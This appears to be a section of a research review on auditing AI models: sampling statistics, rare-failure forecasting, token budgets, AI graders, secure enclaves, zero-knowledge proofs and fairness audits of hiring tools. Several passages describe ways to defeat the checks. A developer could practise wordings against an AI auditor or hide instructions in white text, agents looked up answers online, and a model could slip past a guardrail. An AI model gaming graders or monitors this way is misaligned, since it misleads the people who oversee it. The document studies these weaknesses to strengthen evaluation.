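A random subset of a benchmark measures the same average as the whole, with a wider margin of error. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points with 14,000 questions and 5 points with 100.

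Researchers can do better by choosing the questions. A method called tinyBenchmarks uses older models' answers to estimate how hard each question is, then predicts a new model's full score from a few well-chosen questions. Hugging Face reports that 100 questions were enough to estimate scores on the 14,000-question MMLU test with an error of about 2%. The prediction depends on the same questions being hard for the new model. If a model is unusually strong in one area, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on virology, that pattern could break, and the subset might not reveal the strength.

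Some subsets of a benchmark preserve only the ranking of models. Researchers cut the computing for HELM, a large suite of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept the models in nearly the same order. On agent benchmarks, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, and it comes from keeping the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This filter suits a safety audit less well than a leaderboard, because it removes the tasks that earlier agents almost never completed, and a new dangerous ability would probably appear on those first.

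### One attempt or many

A test that allows one attempt per task measures how often the model succeeds first time. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 2% of attempts. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so ten attempts give about an 18% chance of at least one success. A hundred attempts give about 87%. An auditor who tried the task five times would most likely see five failures and might report that the model can't do it.

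The formula can fail when someone applies it to an average over many tasks, because the chance of success may vary between tasks and one attempt at each can't show how. A success rate of 2% could mean that every task has a 2% chance. It could also mean that half the tasks have a 4% chance and the rest are impossible, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve only 49% of the tasks. Or the model could always solve 2% of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case more attempts would add nothing.

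Hugging Face cites results from τ-bench, a customer-service test, in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success and the runs were independent, the second figure would be less than 2% (0.6^8). The agent must therefore have handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Attempts within a single run also depend on one another, because the model can see its earlier answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run. When the models got no feedback, over 90% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating itself. Outside a test, a failed attempt may make the next one harder by alerting a defender, or easier by teaching the attacker something.

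Extra attempts are also less useful to someone who can't recognise a success. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may not know for weeks whether an attempt has. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, further submissions raised the share of solved runs by 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they did not. The 9-point gain overstates the benefit of extra attempts without feedback, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right.

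### Failures too rare for the test

A model used by millions of people has many chances to fail. If it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003. In general, the bound after n clean tests is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A bound of 0.3% allows up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower it to one failure in ten million uses, an auditor would need about 30 million clean tests, all representative of real use.

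Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each test by measuring how close it came to a failure. A model's replies are partly random, so even a query that it normally refuses has some small probability of producing a harmful reply. The method uses these probabilities to forecast the worst query in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful reply for each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
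2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts a straight line for one common family of distributions, and Jones and colleagues argue that these scores belong to it. If they are right, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10^−8 chance of a harmful reply and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−6 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and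 about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000.

The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases.

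To save computing, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a telling keyword within it, and no expert judged whether a reply would help someone. The researchers could calculate that probability in a single pass through the model, but an auditor who sees only text has to sample many replies to each query. Jones and colleagues also tried this, using at least 100 replies per query and a keyword check. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. A forecast from 1,000 queries would take at least 100,000 replies, so black-box auditors save much less computing.

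The method also assumes that future queries come from the same population as the test queries, which would not hold if attackers adapted to a model's refusals. The line is fitted to only ten points, and the experiments extended it by at most three orders of magnitude because checking a longer forecast would have taken too much computing. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires extending it by six orders of magnitude.

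### Caps on tokens and steps

Evaluators usually limit the tokens, steps or time an agent may spend on a task, so the score measures what the model can do within that budget. The limit used to make little difference, because agents soon got stuck. That has changed for cyber tasks since November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per task and a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep going. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

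A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but repeated runs add up. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for one model.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's progress look about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Using the same cap for every model can therefore distort comparisons between generations.

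AISI nevertheless uses the 2.5-million cap to track trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, the newest models solve too many tasks for anyone to calculate a horizon. The low cap makes the existing tasks hard enough to tell models apart. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate at the higher cap seems to exceed the length of any task AISI tested.

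AISI also uses longer simulations of attacks on computer networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have concluded that no model could carry out the attack. In a separate AISI study of seven models, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

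The effect is much weaker on some other kinds of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit from the top of the usual range to the new limit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
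|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks, and gains there varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because evaluators already allow generous budgets. A stricter cap would have lowered their scores, since AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped at any point, so a low cap saves money and adds little bias. Kapoor and colleagues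 likewise found that setting models to reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens must also choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs using the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath they raised it only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did better with a single long run, so no single way of dividing the tokens brings out the full ability of every model.

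### Short tasks in place of long ones

A token cap can make a test of long tasks measure only performance on short ones, even if the tasks stay the same. AISI compared the tokens that agents needed with the time that skilled humans needed on cyber and software tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures look the same as failures of ability.

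Long tasks are also expensive to prepare, because experts have to attempt them to establish how long they take. AISI's cyber suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. AISI's estimates for the most capable models depend heavily on those six tasks.

Evaluators sometimes remove the expensive part of a task. OpenAI offers a cheaper version of its PaperBench benchmark, in which the agent writes code to reproduce a paper's results but nobody runs it. This roughly halves the cost of the agent's work, to about $4,000, and cuts the cost of marking from $66 to $10 a paper. Evaluators can still judge whether the code looks right, but they no longer measure whether it reproduces the results.

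Success on short tasks is a poor predictor of success on long ones. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, it will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. But agents can repair mistakes. In the runs that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. In short tasks, few errors accumulate and agents seldom need to recover from them, so a prediction based on these tasks could be too high or too low.

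### AI graders in place of experts

Open-ended work needs a grader, and expert time is scarce. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria, and its evaluators use a language model to apply them. Grading a paper costs $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and would cost about $830 with the larger o1.

With an AI grader, the score measures how often a second model accepts the work, which may differ from how often an expert would. In HealthBench, doctors write the criteria and a model applies them. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the grader. They list its limits as one possible reason why HealthBench scores barely rose with larger budgets. A grader that can't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one would miss improvement from one to the other.

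Repeated attempts give a grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that always answers wrongly has a 63% chance of being marked correct at least once in 100 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this problem and found that unreliable marking did not explain the gains from splitting a budget into many runs. Other auditors can have experts mark a sample of the answers and use the results to correct the total.

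Replacing an AI grader with fixed rules does not guarantee better marking. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. AI graders can also do work that nobody would pay people to do. Kapoor and colleagues used one to search 1,634 transcripts for shortcuts, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. On one benchmark, they identified eight cases in which an agent had found the answer online, all of which would have counted as successes if only accuracy had been measured.

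### Falling prices and longer tasks

Computing may soon become cheap enough to make these savings unnecessary. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. If the cost of agent evaluations fell at the same rate, one that costs $40,000 today would cost about $3,100 in a year and $240 in two.

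That estimate is for reaching a fixed level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games. Estimates also vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. More importantly, much of the saving comes from switching to a newer, cheaper model that performs equally well. An audit is about one particular model, so the auditor can't switch and has to pay whatever that model costs to run.

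Meanwhile, the tasks are getting longer. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year, and later models exceeded that trend. At that rate, AISI's relationship between human time and tokens implies that tasks at the edge of a model's ability would need roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. A 13-fold annual fall in token prices would more than offset this, but a twofold fall would not. Roodman and Bye's figure can't show which is closer to the actual fall for the newest models, because it combines cheaper tokens with models that need fewer of them.

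The totals are already large for the longest tasks. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens while rebuilding an existing program from scratch. At $1.25 per million tokens, the price of input to GPT-5 in 2025, a billion-token attempt would cost $1,250, and a hundred would cost $125,000.

An auditor who postpones an expensive test until it is affordable may get the result only when attackers can afford the same computing. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) points out that thorough testing now costs millions of dollars a year, while the abilities it would reveal soon become cheap for many people to use. AISI is therefore developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget for its tests by checking whether a model continues to complete new tasks as its computing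 increases.

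## Tests that fit inside secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A larger computing budget does not help an auditor who cannot safely bring the test and the model together. The developer wants to hide the model, and the auditor wants to hide the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict with two sets for each side. P is the information that a side wants to keep from the other, and R is the information that it needs from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when neither of these overlaps is empty:

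developer's P ∩ auditor's R

auditor's P ∩ developer's R

An auditor may need access to a developer's secrets, including the weights, the architecture and the training data. The developer seldom needs to read the test questions, but does need assurance that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the auditor work, which exposes the test to the developer.

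Some developers promise not to keep the questions that auditors send to their servers, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify that they keep this promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Their caution seems reasonable, since research cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

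Hiding a test from the developer can also make it less effective. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access to the model would give auditors most of that benefit, though the auditors might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

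A neutral person who saw both the model and the test could solve the problem, but developers may not want to give an outsider that much control. A secure enclave can do part of this person's job.

### How an enclave audit works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program in encrypted memory, which the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program and files it ran. The statement identifies each file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer builds into each chip. Before sending any secrets, each side checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the one it expects. As Trask and colleagues point out, this comparison is informative only if the program is public and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. Otherwise the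 hash shows that some fixed program is running but not what the program does.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned these features into a procedure for testing models:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model into an enclave, which makes a quantised copy. The enclave publishes an attestation with the hashes of both versions, so outsiders can confirm that one came from the other. Developers can skip this step if the full model fits.
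2. A fresh enclave starts and publishes an encryption key. The developer uses it to send the model, and the auditor uses it to send the questions and the scoring code. Neither side can read the other's files.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that prevents either side's code from tampering with the rest of the system.
4. The scoring code produces one aggregate result, such as the share of correct answers. The enclave publishes it in a public log with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and questions, then shuts down.
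5. When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave checks its hash against the log and refuses to run a different model. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit result.

The last step deals with silent substitution more directly than the statistical tests for changed models, because a user can check every reply. It also costs more, because the developer has to run the public service inside enclaves. If the public uses the full model but the auditor tested the quantised copy, the attestations show only that the two are related, not that they behave alike.

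### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs) and lack the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. They used 500 prompts from each of three fixed benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise, and real user messages that sometimes provoke toxic replies. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary CPU server and an ordinary GPU.

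| | Enclave (CPU) | Ordinary CPU | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself made little difference to the scores or the speed. Most of the loss came from running a reduced model on CPUs. Inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary CPU.

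The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. Besides running at lower precision, the enclave version could process less text at once. The scoring program could not parse about one reply in ten, and accuracy on the remaining replies was 57.4%. The paper also reports 54.6% for the GPU without explaining how that relates to the 58.9%, so the like-for-like difference may be only a few points.

The toxicity test was too small to show whether quantisation had weakened the model's safeguards. The rates of 2.4% and 2.6% are 12 and 13 toxic replies out of 500, each with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. In a separate comparison of 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies, Schnabl and colleagues counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies and suggest that quantisation may have minimal effect on toxicity, but these counts are too small to rule out a 50% increase.

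The enclave prototype is so slow that an auditor would have to stick to short, fixed questions, whatever property they wanted to measure. Suppose an agent test uses 10 million tokens. At 1.84 tokens a second, the prototype would take about 63 days and cost $580, while the ordinary GPU would take 14 hours and cost $12. AISI has allowed 50 million tokens for a single cyber task, and one attempt that used them all would take the prototype more than ten months.

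### Faster enclaves

GPU enclaves have since removed most of this delay. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to reduce the overhead to about five times ordinary GPU inference, and later measurements are much lower. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia H200, a GPU with a built-in confidential mode. Protection lengthened the wait between tokens by 73.9% when the server handled one request at a time, and by 35.2% when it handled 64 together.

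Much larger models now fit in enclaves too. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight protected H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform. They put the overhead at 5% to 7% for ordinary use and 33% to 38% when auditors also recorded the model's internal values.

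Recording internal values adds more overhead because of the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but all data passing between the two chips must be encrypted. Normally the software saves the sequence of operations for one token and replays it with a single instruction, which keeps traffic low. The recording tool cannot work during a replay, so the CPU must send the operations one by one. In a separate comparison, turning off the replay accounted for nearly all of the extra overhead. Better software could keep the replay for layers the auditor is not studying.

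With overheads of 7% to 74%, the 14-hour agent test would take about 15 to 24 hours on a GPU enclave, so the 63-day figure for the CPU enclave no longer reflects what the technology can do. An auditor with GPU enclaves can run long tasks and test a large model without quantizing it to 4 bits. The main limits are now what the two sides can agree on, what information may leave the enclave, and how much they trust its makers.

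### The first double-blind tests

In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tested one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in this way. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the PySyft software used in the tests, reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. An earlier trial in 2024 had used GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

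Both sides may also want to keep code secret, because the developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets and the auditor's scoring code can reveal the test. But neither side wants to run the other's hidden code if it might copy files out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions. These functions perform ordinary mathematical operations, and none can send data over a network.

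Enclaves reduce the need for trust but don't remove it. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. In the Google pilot, the company being tested also owned the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers and the soundness of the hardware to protect them from that company.

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware. Schambach and colleagues did not design their system to withstand side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. They also found that in common cloud set-ups, an administrator can run commands inside a protected machine and read its data, even though the machine passes attestation. They address this by giving the decryption keys only to the program that both sides have checked.

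Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each reader can rely on whichever one they trust. This makes the result more credible but puts the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose both the model and the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker. It shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. For an AI model, the developer proves a statement of the form

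C(x, w) = y

where C is the calculation, x is the question, w contains the secret weights and every intermediate value, and y is the answer. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds or seconds without learning w.

In 2024, South, Camuto and colleagues showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* how a developer can prove that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated score on a dataset. Whoever computes the proof needs both the weights and the test questions, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the developer can therefore see the whole audit. The method suits public benchmarks, where the auditor doesn't need to keep the questions secret but doubts the developer's arithmetic or honesty.

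*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the network, and these take up much more memory than the weights. It has to compute short fingerprints of all this data, called commitments, so that it cannot change the numbers later. Functions that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications require large lookup tables.

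Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that no single step dominates in all of them. In one of them, zkLLM, calculating the intermediate values took up to 44% of the time. Proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on a 2,048-token prompt took 47.8 seconds, about 249 times as long as running the layer. All 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. A proof can also fail for lack of memory. Another system, DeepProve, handled a model with 0.27 billion parameters but failed on the 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried.

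The next table converts published speeds into times for the ten-million-token test. The hardware and models differ, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Time for ten million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU | 8 billion | 14 hours |
| GPU enclave | 8 billion | 15 to 24 hours |
| CPU enclave | 8 billion, at 4 bits | 63 days |
| Proof with DeepProve | 0.27 billion | 81 days |
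| Proof with zkLLM | 13 billion | 45 days |
| Proof with Attestable's system | 31 billion | 2 days |

The zkLLM figure covers only reading the prompt, and generating text would take longer if the prover had to start again for each new token. The figure for 31 billion parameters comes from the company Attestable, whose system works directly on 8-bit whole numbers. This is a large advance on the other systems. In April 2026, Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. But GLM-5.1, which already runs in an enclave, is 24 times larger than the model in Attestable's example.

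Proving only a sample of the answers takes much less computation than proving them all. The developer first commits to every answer in a long test, and the auditor then picks, say, 60 at random and asks for proofs. If the developer has faked 5% of the answers, the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95^60, or less than 5%, so the auditor would very likely catch the cheating. A developer who faked only a few critical answers would probably escape detection.

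In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compare these options. They recommend a full proof when a regulator needs lasting evidence about one particular output, such as a disputed credit decision, and sampling or enclaves for large volumes. Their experiments used models of up to 3.5 million parameters. A safety evaluation with thousands of long replies is closer to the high-volume case, so for now enclaves are the more practical choice.

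### What the auditor gives up

In the proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured, the developer first quantises the model, converting its weights to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly different copy. The difference may not matter for average accuracy, but it is more of a concern for rare failures. In the enclave prototype, a test with 500 prompts could not show whether quantisation affected toxicity. GPU enclaves avoid most of this problem.

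Secure enclaves do not let auditors question a model freely. A human tester who gets an odd reply will usually follow it up, and many of the best findings come from unplanned questions. In an enclave audit, both sides approve the code before it runs. The code can adapt its questions to the model's replies, but only in ways planned in advance, and a new idea needs another round of approval. Where each round takes days, auditors will tend to reuse a fixed question set that the developer has already accepted.

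When an agent searches the web or calls another company's service, each request can carry part of the secret test out of the enclave. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a tool-using agent in an enclave, which added a delay of 25% to 38%. But the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, so this setup would not have hidden test questions from the model's developer. A double-blind agent test needs the model, the tools and a simulated environment inside the enclave. That is feasible for many programming and hacking tasks, but much less feasible for tasks that depend on the live internet.

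An auditor who receives only an aggregate result also loses the transcripts. From the score alone, the auditor could not tell whether agents had looked up answers online, as some did in the runs that Kapoor and colleagues analysed. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, a reader who saw only the 51.4% result would not have known that the model had answered about a tenth of the questions in the wrong format.

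Developers accept a single score because it can reveal so little. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries at most nine bits. A ten-million-token transcript is about 40 megabytes of text, or 1% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Malicious scoring code could not leak all the weights through it, but could easily leak the model's design or hidden instructions. If the developer has checked the code, though, the enclave could encrypt the transcripts so that only the auditor could read them. The developer would lose little by this if the model is already on sale, since anyone can buy its replies.

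Enclaves can give auditors more access than an ordinary API does. The developer can load a version of the model without safety filters, and the attestation confirms which version ran. Pour Demain's system lets auditors record and alter internal values while limiting what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard interface for such work, intended to find suppressed abilities and hidden mechanisms that tests of outputs may miss. More detailed results make it easier to extract secrets, so the developer and the auditor have to negotiate a limit for each kind of signal. Bucknall and colleagues point out that auditors have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because a developer who dislikes the terms can withdraw.

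### An AI auditor inside the enclave

Several researchers have proposed putting a second AI model in the enclave to do the auditor's work. The second model would prompt the first, read the full transcripts and release only a verdict. Both sides would agree on its instructions beforehand, and a simple filter could restrict its output to yes or no. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that a capable model could act as a trusted third party in problems too complex for cryptography alone. Programmers have since built a working prototype with an open-weight model.

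Using an AI auditor inside the enclave is a good answer to the complaint that enclave tests are rigid, because the auditor can follow up a strange answer without a new round of approval and can notice that an agent cheated. The developer still learns nothing about the questions, and the auditor's client learns one bit per run.

The weak point is the AI auditor's judgement. Both sides will want to inspect the auditor, which favours an open-weight model. But the developer can then test wordings on an identical copy until one reliably produces a favourable verdict. Bicakci considers a similar attack on AI systems that score grant proposals, where an applicant hides instructions in white text or in the file's metadata. The proposed design removes hidden text and records anything suspicious, but Bicakci treats the problem as open. In a safety audit, the material under review includes the tested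 model's replies, so a developer could train the model to use the persuasive wording in them.

A closed model would be harder to practise against, but it might leak the developer's secrets through its verdicts, for instance by raising a false alarm whenever it detected a certain training method. A majority vote among five models from different companies would make such leaks harder, because at least three of the models would have to cooperate.

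Supporters also suggest an appeals process. A developer who believes a verdict is wrong could submit more evidence inside the enclave, and a public record of failed appeals would discourage developers from appealing just to seek a better result. Appeals would correct false alarms, so the AI auditor could flag problems more readily. They would do little about missed problems, because the developer has no reason to appeal a clean verdict and the human auditor cannot see the transcripts. A yes-or-no answer would also leave out any danger that nobody asked about.

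Human experts could partly remedy this by reading a random sample of transcripts under strict supervision and comparing their judgements with the AI auditor's. Without such a check, the auditor's verdict is another proxy metric, which measures what one model flags and has an unknown bias.

### A valid proof of a poor test

An attestation or a proof guarantees that a particular calculation took place, but not that it measured the right thing. For example, Jin and colleagues' system proves that an agent's reply passed through a guardrail, a program that screens for unsafe content. In their experiment the guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the proof would have been equally valid for the 46% that it missed. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and learn to get around it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a proof of safety.

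The same gap affects proofs about models. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller calculation. The proof is still correct because the provider did run the declared model, but a customer who paid for the abilities of a large model gets those of a small one.

Scaramuzza and colleagues add that a proof covers the model the developer committed to, which may not be the one running in the public service. Users can check whether the two match only if the service also provides attestations, as in the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' procedure.

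A developer could also run many honest tests and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. Each score could have had a valid attestation. In the procedure by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave publishes one attestation when it starts and another with the result. If a public log kept both, outsiders could at least count the tests whose results never appeared.

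## Measuring harm to people whose data must stay private

An enclave lets an auditor run calculations on private records without anyone reading them, but the auditor still can't use facts that were never recorded. To check whether a hiring tool is fair to Black applicants, an auditor needs to know which applicants are Black and which applicants the tool selected. Many definitions of fairness also require knowing who could have done the job. Of these, employers reliably record only the selections. Many applicants don't state their race, and an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

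### Selection rates and error rates

The easiest fairness metrics to compute compare selection rates, because these require no record of who was qualified. The demographic parity gap subtracts one group's rate from another's, while the impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the most selected group. A standard called equal error rates compares the tool's mistakes instead. It requires the share of qualified people rejected to be the same in each group, and also the share of unqualified people selected.

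A tool can have equal selection rates and very unequal error rates, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants selected | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
| Share of qualified people selected | 80% | 40% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 0% | 40% |

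A qualified person in group A is twice as likely to be selected as one in group B, even though the parity gap is zero and the impact ratio is 1.0. Within group B, the tool does no better than random selection.

Selection rates can also raise a false alarm. If 50 people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified, a tool that selects exactly those 80 makes no mistakes, but its impact ratio is 0.6.

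To measure error rates, an employer could ask experts to reassess a sample of applications, or hire some people the tool rejected and see how well they do the job. Both are expensive, and the experts or managers who judge the results may be biased themselves. The experiment on estimating fairness gaps from a model's outputs measured only the parity gap, so its encouraging results don't show that the method works for error rates.

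### What New York City's audits report

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires audits to include selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* says audits must also cover combinations of these categories, such as Black women, but may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

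The law sets no minimum impact ratio. Readers usually apply the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of each group does, the audit reports a ratio of 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 10% and they all come from one group. The audits also leave out age and disability. According to Cen and Alur, an auditor may exclude data from particular periods if the report discloses this.

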